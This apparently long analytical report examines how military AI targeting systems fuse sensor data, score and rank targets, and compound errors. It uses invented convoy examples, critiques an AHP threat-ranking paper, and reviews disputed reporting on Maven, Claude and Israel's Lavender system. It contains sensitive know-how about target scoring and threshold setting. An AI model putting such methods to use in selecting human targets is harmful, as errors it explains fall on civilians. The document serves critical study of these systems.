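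Such a mistake can reinforce itself. Once the software has attached the phone to a minibus, it may assign later signals from the phone to the same minibus, particularly if the vehicle actually carrying the phone is travelling close by. The operator then sees a long, consistent history linking the phone to the minibus. Only an observation that separates the two vehicles, such as the phone turning off the road while the minibus drives on, would expose the error.

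### An old record treated as current

Records go out of date, but a database may give an old entry as much weight as a new one. Suppose a building was certainly a barracks when an analyst last checked it, and such buildings have a 10% chance of passing to civilian use each year. After eight years, the chance that it is still a barracks is about 43%. If the database stores only the word "barracks", the software may treat that label as certain. Copying an entry to a new system can also hide its age, because the transfer date may replace the date of the last check.

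A newer observation helps only if it reaches the record that the targeting software reads. At Minab in Iran, an analyst reportedly recorded changes around a school, but in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

Evidence about something that changes quickly can be out of date within seconds. The second stage of Bhutia and colleagues' system labels an aircraft hostile, suspicious or non-hostile, based on its probable type and whether it is pointing at the observer and closing in. This stage was 93% accurate when it classified each second separately. When the researchers used Dempster's rule to carry earlier evidence forward, accuracy fell to 85%, because evidence of an aircraft's approach still counted after it had turned away. They restored the 93% by discarding the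 accumulated evidence whenever a new observation differed from it by more than a set amount.

The 93% measures agreement with labels that the researchers derived from their own rules, so it isn't evidence that software can infer a pilot's intentions. The fall to 85% is still a fair demonstration of the mechanism. But discarding old evidence requires a new observation that contradicts it, so nothing would trigger the reset for a building that nobody has looked at again.

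### A doubtful label passed on as fact

In many systems, one model's output becomes another's input. For example, a classifier labelled the minibus "armoured carrier" with a score of 72%. Suppose a second model estimates an 80% chance that a column is military if it contains an armoured carrier, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If the classifier passes on only the label, the second model will output 80%. If it also passes on the 72%, the answer is 0.72 × 80% + 0.28 × 5%, or about 59%. This is still too high if the classifier's score is inflated.

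Passing on uncertainty isn't enough if the next stage handles it badly. In the design by Bhutia and colleagues, the first stage separates ignorance from disbelief and sends its full set of beliefs to the second, which converts them into threat levels. Both "bomber or airliner" and complete ignorance of the type count as a medium threat. A medium-threat aircraft on an attacking course meets their definition of "hostile", even if its type is unknown, while a recognised airliner on the same course would only be "suspicious".

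Errors also accumulate when every step has to be right. Suppose software translates a call, links the phone to a person, matches the phone to a vehicle and classifies the vehicle. If each step is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the time. An operator shown only the last step's confidence will see 90%. With ten such steps, the chance that all are right falls to about 35%. If the errors tend to occur together, the chances are higher, but they can't exceed 90%, the rate for a single step.

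### Do chained models compound errors or correct them?

In July 2026, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, focused a joint project on how errors accumulate. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* follows a fictional attack in which an army tracks every phone that enters a disused community centre. One phone sends a text in a regional dialect. The duty translator is unavailable, and the automated translation contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure. Software matches the phone's SIM card to a 30-year-old man named Christo and rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing someone as a member.

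The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes social media posts, calls to known soldiers and three trips near a base. The analyst skips part of it and confirms the score. A drone then films people loading trucks. Its software labels them "military-aged males" because of their size and gait, and the analyst urgently recommends a strike.

The pieces of evidence aren't independent, even though they look varied. Software translated both the text and the captions on Christo's posts, so if it handled the dialect poorly, it could have distorted both. Someone who lives near a base could easily know soldiers and drive past it without belonging to their army. The drone footage doesn't confirm that Christo is at the site or that he wrote the text.

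Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, describes military AI as a series of algorithms "chained together, each with their own pitfalls", whose faults feed into one another. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she cites an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. By her account, a model mistook a word like "payment" for "payload", which led to people being added to a target list. Someone caught that mistake, but Khlaaf doubts that staff will always check under time pressure. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, similarly warns that algorithmic errors can cascade undetected until an operator acts on false data.

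Neither the story nor the interview measures how often this happens. Khlaaf puts the baseline accuracy of such systems at 30% to 60%. If four independent steps were each right 60% of the time, all four would be right only 13% of the time, but one range probably does not fit translation, vehicle recognition and phone matching. The "payment" case shows that an error in one model can reach a target list and that people can sometimes stop it.

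The case for fusion is that independent sources can correct one another. Albergotti (2026) makes a version of this argument in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reporting that closer study of satellite imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the Minab strike. He argues that AI can take in far more such material than human analysts can. An analyst with three sources on the nine vehicles would certainly be better placed than one with a single blurred image.

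Both arguments can be right because they concern different arrangements. Each extra step adds a chance of error when every model depends on the one before, whereas an extra source can help catch errors when several sources answer the same question separately. Real systems mix the two arrangements, and a diagram of data feeds may not show which one an operator is relying on.

Suppose two independent reports put the probability that the convoy is military at 77%, and a third source with the same error rates does not flag it. That source misses 10% of military vehicles and correctly leaves 95% of civilian ones unflagged, so the likelihood ratio is 10 divided by 95, or about 0.11. The probability falls to 26%, which might well save the families. But if the system has counted one intercept three times, the same result lowers the displayed probability only from 98% to 86%, when counting the intercept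 once would give about 2%.

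## How targets are scored and ranked, and how one error reverses the order

Fusion gives a headquarters a large number of objects, each with a label, a position and a confidence figure. To rank them, software must reduce the data on each object to a single number. The standard textbook method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. One misplaced column of data or one wrong label can move nine vehicles full of families above a rocket unit in the ranking.

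Armed forces don't publish their scoring formulas, so the convoy example uses a general scoring method from management and engineering, with invented weights and values.

### The weighted sum

Nobody can sensibly add vehicles to kilometres, so the software first puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale for vehicle count runs from 0 to 10, a column of nine vehicles gets 0.9. The software then multiplies each value by a weight, which represents how much that feature matters, and adds up the results:

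score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the value of a feature and each w is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The last step is to sort the objects from highest score to lowest.

Suppose a headquarters uses five features: vehicle count, movement, proximity to friendly troops, weapon type (how dangerous the object's recognised weapons are) and emitter match (how closely its radio or phone signals resemble known enemy ones). The list includes the convoy and a combatant unit of two rocket launchers parked beside a track.

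| Feature | Weight | Convoy: value | Convoy: points | Unit: value | Unit: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle count | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| Movement | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Proximity | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.140 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
| Weapon type | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| Emitter match | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Score | 1.00 | | 0.370 | | 0.645 |

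The unit correctly ranks first, but only because weapon type and emitter match together carry 60% of the weight. The convoy has the higher value on three of the five features. If staff gave all five features equal weight, which might look neutral, the convoy of families would score 0.52 and the unit 0.50, so the convoy would rank first even though every label and measurement would be correct.

A score of 0.645 mixes evidence that an object is military, such as the emitter match, with features like proximity that affect how much a military object would matter, so it doesn't mean a 64.5% chance of anything.

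### Where the weights come from

The simplest way to set weights is to ask experienced officers. Most people find it hard to divide 100 points among a dozen features, so the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, has them compare two features at a time. For each pair, an officer states how many times more important one feature is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an officer considers weapon type twice as important as emitter match, and emitter match three times as important as vehicle count. To be consistent, the officer should also rate weapon type six times as important as vehicle count. Those three answers would give weights of 0.6 for weapon type, 0.3 for emitter match and 0.1 for vehicle count.

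Real answers rarely fit together so neatly, and AHP measures the misfit. The software arranges the answers in a square table and calculates the table's largest eigenvalue, a number that equals the number of features, n, when all the answers agree and exceeds it when they don't. The consistency index is

CI = (largest eigenvalue − n) / (n − 1)

The consistency ratio is this index divided by the average index for tables of random answers, which is about 0.58 for three features. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable. If the officer had answered three instead of six, the ratio would be about 0.05. If the officer had called weapon type and vehicle count equally important, the ratio would be about 0.32, and someone should ask the officer to reconsider the answers.

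However, the ratio measures only whether the answers agree with one another. An officer who misread the form and entered every comparison backwards would get a perfect ratio of 0 and weights of 11% for weapon type, 22% for emitter match and 67% for vehicle count.

AHP also has a weakness that its critics call rank reversal, in which adding or removing one object changes the order of the others. In its original form, the method also compares the objects in pairs and converts the results for each feature into shares that add up to 1. Suppose vehicle count and weapon type have equal weights. A column has nine times as many vehicles as a lone launcher, so it gets 0.9 for count and the launcher gets 0.1. The launcher's weapons are eight times as dangerous, so it gets 0.89 for weapon type and the column gets 0.11. The column leads narrowly, by 0.506 to 0.494. An identical column then appears on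 another road. The two columns split most of the points for count, so each column's total falls to 0.287. The launcher's total falls only to 0.426, which puts it in first place, even though there is no new information about the launcher or the first column. When the second column leaves the area, the first returns to the top. Designers can avoid this by rating each object against a fixed scale, so that a new arrival doesn't change the values of the others.

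*A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) uses AHP to rank nine kinds of airborne threat, from a single fighter to a cruise missile, on six criteria that include range, speed, lethality and intent. Comparing the six criteria in pairs takes 15 judgements, and comparing the nine threats on each criterion takes another 216. A list of forty targets would need 780 judgements for each criterion, so an army could realistically use pairwise comparison to set weights but not to score a long list. Sahni and Das estimated the weights for their final ranking from fuzzy rules, such as one that rates a fast, low, close fighter on a strike mission as a high threat. Those rules came from intuition and expert opinion, with some tuning in simulation, so the weights still depend on judgement.

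Software can also learn weights from past choices. Developers collect cases where a commander ranked one target above another, and an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores reproduce as many of those choices as possible. This may capture knowledge that officers can't easily put into numbers. But the weights then reflect what commanders chose, which isn't always what they should have chosen. If most approved targets in an earlier campaign were moving columns, movement will get a high weight, even if commanders picked those columns because of the weapons they carried. If a strike killed civilians and nobody recorded the mistake, the strike stays in the data as an example of a good choice.

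Operators' choices may also depend on an earlier ranking. If they mostly accepted targets near the top of the old list, their decisions will seem to confirm the old weights, and an algorithm that learns from those decisions will reproduce those weights.

### One error at a time

Each case below starts from the correct scores and changes one thing.

| What goes wrong | Convoy | Combatant unit | First place |
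|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.370 | 0.645 | Unit |
| Vehicle count and weapon type exchange weights | 0.570 | 0.470 | Convoy |
| The software labels the trucks as launchers | 0.650 | 0.645 | Convoy |
| The unit's emitter data are missing and count as zero | 0.370 | 0.445 | Unit |

An ordinary bug could swap the weights. Suppose a file stores the weights as an unlabeled row of numbers, and the software matches them to the features by position. An update then changes the order of the data columns, so that weapon type comes first and vehicle count fourth. The convoy's nine vehicles now add 0.315 points to its score instead of 0.090, and the unit's rockets add 0.090 instead of 0.315.

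The bug wouldn't trigger an alarm, because the weights still add up to 1 and every score still lies between 0 and 1. As with any weighting error, checking the evidence on the convoy wouldn't reveal it. However, because the bug affects every object, large columns would move up throughout the list. Someone who looked at the whole list might notice this, but an operator working through one entry at a time probably wouldn't.

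Mistakes of this kind get through review. In the paper by Sahni and Das, the table that compares the six criteria repeats the judgements, weights and consistency index from a table that compares aircraft by range. The weights in the criteria table add up to 0.86 instead of 1 because the other three rows of the range table are missing. The order of the criteria also changes between tables. One table lists lethality fourth, intent fifth and angle of attack sixth, while the next lists angle of attack fourth, lethality fifth and intent sixth. The final weights are 38% for angle of attack, 13% for lethality and less than 1% for intent. The printed tables don't show which order the software used, but if it used the earlier one, the 38% belongs to lethality.

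Their last step contains a clearer error. They used a standard method called TOPSIS, which ranks objects by how close they are to an imaginary worst threat that has the highest weighted value on every criterion. TOPSIS finds those values by comparing all the aircraft on one criterion at a time. The printed figures are instead the largest and smallest of each aircraft's own six values, so the calculation compared a fighter's speed with the same fighter's angle of attack. Their ranking put the tactical ballistic missile first of nine and the AWACS, a radar surveillance aircraft, last. The standard method, applied to the same numbers with higher values treated as more threatening on every criterion, ranks the missile last and the AWACS third.

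The corrected order isn't sensible either, because it puts "other", which is a low threat under the paper's own rules, in second place. There may be further faults in the data. The study is an academic simulation and doesn't show how often military software has such bugs. But Sahni and Das tested their method against the fuzzy rules and found that it performed "satisfactorily", which suggests that a general check on results can miss a calculation that runs in the wrong direction.

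When the software mislabels the trucks as launchers, the convoy ranks above the unit by only 0.005 points. The error raises the convoy's value for weapon type by 0.8, which at a weight of 0.35 adds 0.28 points to its score, just more than the unit's lead of 0.275. An error of the same size in movement would have added 0.08 points and left the order unchanged. Operators may not see how close the scores are, since a list numbered 1 and 2 looks the same whether the gap is 0.005 or 0.5.

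The result also depends on how the software combines nine labels into one value for the convoy. If it takes the average, all nine vehicles must be mislabelled before the convoy overtakes the unit, and a single mistake raises the convoy only to about 0.40. If it takes the highest value, one mislabelled minibus is enough. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one such mistake among nine vehicles was 37%. A designer might still prefer the highest value, because an average could hide one real launcher travelling with eight trucks.

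When the margin is only 0.005, an unrelated event can reverse the order again. Suppose the scale for vehicle count runs up to the largest column on the list instead of stopping at ten. If someone adds a column of thirty vehicles, the mislabelled convoy falls to 0.590 and the unit to 0.632, which puts the unit back in first place. The convoy is still mislabelled and will return to the top when the larger column is removed from the list, but an operator who sees the new order might assume that someone has corrected the label.

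The missing emitter data lower the unit's score by 0.200 points, but it still ranks above the convoy. Whether an error changes the order depends on the size of the lead, which has shrunk from 0.275 to 0.075, so a much smaller mistake about the convoy's weapons would now reverse it. The unit may also have fallen behind other entries, or below the cut line. A zero should mean that a receiver listened and found no match. If no receiver was in range, the software could instead leave the feature out and spread its weight over the other four, which would give the unit 0.593. The software could also fill gaps with the list's average, but if the convoy's emitter data were missing and the average match was 0.5, the convoy would gain 0.100 points for signals that nobody had intercepted.

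A signal attached to the wrong object can do more harm than a missing one, because it changes two scores. If the convoy passes close to the launchers and the software swaps their emitter values, the convoy's score rises to 0.545 and the launchers' score falls to 0.470.

### When apparent threat outweighs doubt

Decision analysts call the weighted sum a compensatory rule, because a high value on one feature makes up for a low value on another. This works for buying a truck, where a low price can make up for poor fuel economy. The rule is less suitable for target lists, because a family's closeness to friendly troops can raise its score but doesn't change the fact that they are civilians.

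Suppose the designers try to solve this by adding a sixth feature, evidence of military status, with a weight of 0.15, and reducing the other weights in proportion. This works in the case of the mislabelled trucks. The unit has 0.9 on the new feature and scores 0.683, while the convoy has 0 and scores 0.553. But an object with no evidence of military status would still outrank the unit if it scored more than about 0.80 on the other five features. A longer column of buses could do that if it was closer to friendly troops, had the same false labels and had picked up the launchers' radio signal. A larger weight for military status would raise that threshold, but high scores on the other features would still offset a lack of evidence that the object is military.

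A stricter method is to multiply each score by the probability that the object is military. A convoy with a 15% probability then falls from 0.650 to 0.098, far below a unit with a 90% probability, which scores 0.581. This works only if the probability is sound. If the fusion software has counted one intercept three times and displays 98%, the convoy scores 0.637 and ranks first again. A gate, a condition that a candidate must pass before it can be ranked, prevents high scores on other factors from making up for a low probability, but it also depends on the evidence behind it.

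Sahni and Das present one such trade as a correct result. In their simulation, a nearby cargo aircraft that intends to attack an airfield ranks above a distant Su-27 fighter. That order is reasonable for someone defending the airfield, but intent carries less than 1% of the weight in the final ranking, while range carries 21%. With those weights, a cargo aircraft coming in to land would score almost the same as one on an attack. Their nine categories include no civilian aircraft, so an airliner would presumably count as "other".

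### Overestimates at the top of a long list

Even if a scoring rule has no bugs and its errors are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the top entries will on average be worse targets than their scores suggest. Sorting by score can put an object at the top because it is important or because errors happened to raise its score.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with a mean of 40, and half of their variance is error. For an object with a score of 90, the best estimate of its true value is

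expected true value = mean + (share of variance that is real) × (score − mean) = 40 + 0.5 × (90 − 40) = 65

The formula assumes that the true values and the errors both follow bell curves, and that the errors average zero and don't depend on the true values. Half of the object's apparent lead over the average is then likely to be due to luck.

Longer lists make this worse because they have more chances for a large error. The next table uses the same assumptions, with a standard deviation of 15 added for the scores.

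| Objects on the list | Average top score | Average true value of the top object |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 64 |
| 5,000 | 95 | 68 |

The top score is on average 16 points too high with forty objects and almost 28 points too high with 5,000. The larger numbers are realistic for the total volume of work, even if not for a single list. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson's estimate that Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. Longer lists do yield better targets, as the last column of the table shows, but the scores rise faster than the true values. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, made a simpler version of the point in June 2026. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"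 he asked, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026).

If all scores contain the same amount of error, the correction moves each of them closer to the mean and leaves their order unchanged. However, a commander who approves every target with an uncorrected score above 80 would still be approving weaker targets than intended.

But the amount of error is rarely the same for every object. Suppose a rocket battery scores 70 and a convoy scores 80. Several sensors have watched the battery for days, and 90% of the variance in scores for objects observed that well is real. One drone has filmed the convoy for two minutes, and only 40% of the variance in scores for objects observed that poorly is real. The best estimates are then 67 for the battery and 56 for the convoy, yet the list puts the convoy first. Sorting by raw score favours the objects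 about which the software has the least reliable information, and these are likely to include nine vehicles that left town an hour ago.

### What is public about ranking in Maven

The best-documented ranking in Maven Smart System is of ways to strike a target that someone has already chosen. *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (Baker, 2026) reconstructs how the interface works from product demonstrations, conferences and military training material. Three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves left to right across columns on the screen, one for each stage of the process. The software recommends which aircraft or missile to use and with which weapon, and an officer selects from the ranked options. This fits the asset-ranking algorithm that CSIS describes. A mistake in that ranking could waste a missile or delay a strike, but it wouldn't by itself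 make a convoy a target.

It is less clear who or what ranks the targets. Albergotti writes that the system can suggest possible targets, but the factors he mentions for ranking, fuel and munitions, again concern how to strike. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, describes a process run largely by staff, in which an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and planners later turn it into a war plan. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) give a general example in which decision-support software for an officer directing artillery and missiles at corps level reports likely threats and will "relay priority for engagement". The word "relay" suggests that the priorities come from elsewhere, but the example doesn't describe Maven. None of these accounts gives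 a list of features, a set of weights or a formula.

Other reports do credit Maven with ranking targets. The News' *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprints the opening of a *Washington Post* report in which three people familiar with the system credit it with helping to provide "target prioritisation" during the war in Iran. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the *Post* also reported, citing two of its sources, that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, issued their coordinates and prioritised them by importance. The wording doesn't make clear whether Claude or an older part of the platform produced the order.

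Later articles are more definite about Claude. Military Times writes that the model "semi-autonomously" ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Next Web uses the same phrase for what Claude and other tools do. None of the three gives a source for the claim, and all appeared after the *Post*'s report, so they may well have repeated it. If so, counting them as separate confirmation would be like counting one intercept three times.

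Several accounts contradict them. Defense One concludes that Claude "appears to be an add-on" that coordinates other modules and doesn't directly recommend targets. Baker writes that language models don't detect targets, fuse sensor data or match weapons to targets, and that Claude lets analysts search and summarise intelligence reports in plain English. Albergotti describes a tool that scans and summarises documents. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up lists of targets.

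The evidence on this side also has gaps. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), which describes Maven's functions much as Defense One does, calls its own picture of the system's structure "somewhat speculative". Product demonstrations show what a company wants buyers to see, and may not cover what a headquarters later built for itself. The source close to Anthropic had an interest in the answer and may not have known it. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June 2026 that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* listed "target identification" among Claude's uses in the strikes. That phrase could mean anything from summarising a file to nominating a building.

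Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Pentagon investigators had found overreliance on AI to be one of several causes of the strike on the school in Minab (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). That weakens the claim made in March that only people were to blame. It doesn't establish that Claude ranked the school or any other target, because "AI" could refer to any part of the platform.

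The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If an analyst asks in plain language for the most important missile batteries in a region, Claude could fetch a list that staff had already ranked, run a scoring function that someone else had written, or rank the batteries itself. To the analyst, all three would look like Claude ranking targets. CSIS describes a Maven tool called Maven Logic that lets users build, without writing code, functions that run on language models, so different headquarters could be using different methods. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports Palantir's statement that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. That statement is compatible with all three possibilities, since a person can select from a list that software has sorted.

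Errors are easier to find in a weighted sum than in a ranking judged by a language model. With a weighted sum, an inspector can read the weights, recalculate the convoy's score by hand and discover that vehicle count has the weight meant for weapon type. If a language model judged the order itself, the inspector would have no table of weights to read, and rewording the request might change the order. The model could explain its ranking fluently, but the explanation might not match how it arrived at the order.

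## Scoring people: the reports on Israel's Lavender system

Software can score people much as it scores convoys. In the Airwars story, a rating of seven out of ten was enough to class a man named Christo as a member of the opposing army. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza in a similar way, although the Israeli military denies it. According to the reports, about 10% of the people Lavender marked were marked wrongly. That figure depends on who counts as a member of an armed group and on how high the army set the threshold at the time.

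### Inferring membership

A clearer image can settle whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, but it rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group, so software has to infer membership from his behaviour and contacts. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such evidence a proxy feature, meaning that it tends to accompany membership but doesn't itself make anyone a lawful target. A uniform is also a proxy, and between regular armies it is so reliable that the remaining doubt hardly matters. Where fighters wear no uniform and mix with civilians, software needs many weaker signs. In Wolf's invented example, a person who shows all ten signs on a list has a 90% chance of being a member. If one sign is missing, the chance falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one.

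*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that revealed the system, gives examples of such signs, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The examples come from a 2021 book by the officer who commanded Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, in 2024.

Some of these signs mean much less in wartime. Suppose that in peacetime 30% of members and 3% of other people change phones within a few months. (These numbers and those in the examples below are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 10, so a new phone is strong evidence of membership. When bombing drives people from their homes and they lose or lend their phones, the shares might rise to 60% and 50%, which would lower the ratio to 1.2. A system that learned the peacetime pattern would still treat a new phone as strong evidence. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*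 (2026) notes that people in a devastated territory may change phones or move repeatedly just to survive.

The army often could not have settled by observation whether a label was right, because the answer depended on how "Hamas operative" was defined. One of Abraham's sources asked whether the term covers someone who draws no salary but helps in various ways, or someone who used to belong and has left. A strike on a launcher usually leaves wreckage that shows whether the label was right, but a strike on a man at home leaves no comparable evidence.

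### What the officers described

Abraham, writing for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. They said that in earlier wars the army had marked only senior commanders for attack in their homes, and an officer had to build a case against each one. After 7 October, the army extended such marking to every member of Hamas's military wing, including junior members whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

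By the officers' account, developers gave Lavender data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and it searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a threshold as a target. Four of the officers said that it had marked about 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior.

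About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. The only remaining check could be to spend about 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, for example by his voice, because the armed wings have no women. This might catch cases where a member had given his phone to his wife, but it would miss those where he had given it to a son or brother. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that phones passed to other men caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

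### What 10% of 37,000 means

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The sample measured precision, so the 10% applies only to people on the list. Those 3,700 people are about 0.16% of the 2.3 million residents, so, as in the launcher example, a low false-positive rate can still produce many errors.

It is unclear how many of these errors led to attacks, partly because the officers' accounts don't fully agree. One said that the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, which means it would have ended at about the time the army reportedly approved wholesale use of the lists. Another said that, some weeks later, everyone Lavender had marked was entered into the software that tracked targets to their homes.

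The 10% figure is imprecise. If staff checked 300 names, sampling error alone would give a range of about 7% to 13%, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff probably also used some of the same intelligence as the software, so a phone registered to the wrong man could have caused the same error in both.

The error rate depends even more on what staff counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that staff checked the sample for affiliation with Hamas, and in another that 10% of those marked were not members of its military wing. These are different groups, because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If 15% of the 33,300 "correct" names belonged to police officers, civil defence workers and officials who took no part in fighting, counting only fighters as members would mean almost 5,000 more people were wrongly marked, and the error rate would rise from 10% to over 23%.

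### Training labels that were too broad

The training data had the same problem. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source didn't consider militants. Engineers call this label error, which means that some of the examples a system learns from are assigned to the wrong class.

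Suppose 20% of fighters, 90% of civil defence workers and 5% of other residents regularly phone a certain ministry office. If developers train the system only on fighters, such calls are four times as common among the training examples as among other residents. If a quarter of the examples are civil defence workers, 37.5% of the examples make such calls, which is 7.5 times the rate among other residents. The system then gives a higher rating to everybody who phones the office, including a shopkeeper who supplies it and was never in the training data.

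Testing won't reveal that a label is too broad if the testers use the same definition. They will count it as correct when the system marks a civil defence worker, so broad labels can raise the measured accuracy while making the list worse. Later use wouldn't necessarily correct the problem either. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, found no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations.

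In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the computer scientist Rainer Rehak identifies Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a few confirmed members and a large population whose status they don't know, and the software rates everyone by how closely they resemble the confirmed members. The method doesn't require a list of confirmed civilians, but without one, developers can't directly count how many civilians the system wrongly marks. The method also works well only if the known members resemble the unknown ones. If Israel mostly knew about senior members, their habits may have been a poor guide to finding junior members.

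### A threshold that moved with demand

B. told Abraham that officers were under constant pressure to produce more targets. On days when nobody's rating was high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

As with vehicles, a high threshold reduces false alarms but misses real targets. In a second invented example from Wolf, an army that requires every sign of membership before marking someone can be 99% sure of each person it marks, but it misses half of all members. The table shows what a lower threshold might do in a town of 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom are members. In each row after the first, the threshold is another ten points lower.

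| Threshold | Members added | Civilians added | Civilians among those added | Civilians on the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 500 | 200 | 29% | 15% |
| 70 | 300 | 600 | 67% | 33% |
| 60 | 150 | 1,500 | 91% | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 60 doubles the number of members on the list, from 950 to 1,900, but multiplies the number of civilians by 47, from 50 to 2,350. Most members have high ratings, so each further reduction adds fewer members and many more civilians.

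The last column understates the problem when the army has run out of targets. If it has already attacked everyone rated 90 or above and lowers the threshold to 80, its new targets are only the people just added. Of these, 29% are civilians, but staff who remember a test at the old threshold would expect 5%.

B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software then began to return police officers and civil defence staff. He gave 37,000 as the peak number, so it may well come from a period with a low threshold or a broad definition. If the sample behind the 10% error rate came from a stricter period, that rate is too low for the 37,000.

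B. nevertheless defended the system, saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Wolf likewise sees no inherent reason for software to produce more false positives than people do. They may be right, but neither gives an error rate for the older method of building a case against each person.

### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says that a person's inclusion in the database can't be the sole basis for treating them as a target. An analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised officer must approve the identification, and a commander then decides whether to strike. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that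 "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

Parts of both accounts could be true. A database can contain ratings, and even if the rules required independent examination, officers may not have followed them in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The military's denial that it uses a system to predict who is a militant contradicts the officers' accounts. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University that is hard to reconcile with the denial. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that rated people by how closely they resembled known militants, and said it had helped find Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that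 people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' description of the method, but it predates the wartime practices they described.

### What later sources add

The central dispute remains open. The IDF updated its explanation in October 2026 and still calls it "completely false" that its tools select targets autonomously. That doesn't fully address the officers' claim that people approved the names but checked very little.

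Outside researchers have had limited access to Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, however, Human Rights Watch could not fully establish what data went into Lavender, and nobody independently audited the 10% error rate. In November 2025, Wolf called the factual basis of Abraham's report debated and used the report only as an illustration.

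Much of the newer material is also based on the same reporting. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared the officers' accounts with the *Guardian*, so that newspaper's coverage was not independent confirmation. Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper in June 2026 arguing that the use of Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Rehak cites journalistic investigations for the data that Lavender draws on, so he mainly contributes an analysis of the method. The introduction to their interview describes Lavender as detecting vehicles and other objects in real time, which fits neither the officers' account nor the IDF's. The documentary *Naza*, which won a special jury prize in Venice in September 2026, presents soldiers' own accounts of the army's methods, but Abraham co-directed it.

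Commentators on both sides now treat Lavender as a working AI targeting system. Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, argues that Lavender became an inevitable part of the conflict. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombing look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neither claim helps establish Lavender's error rate.

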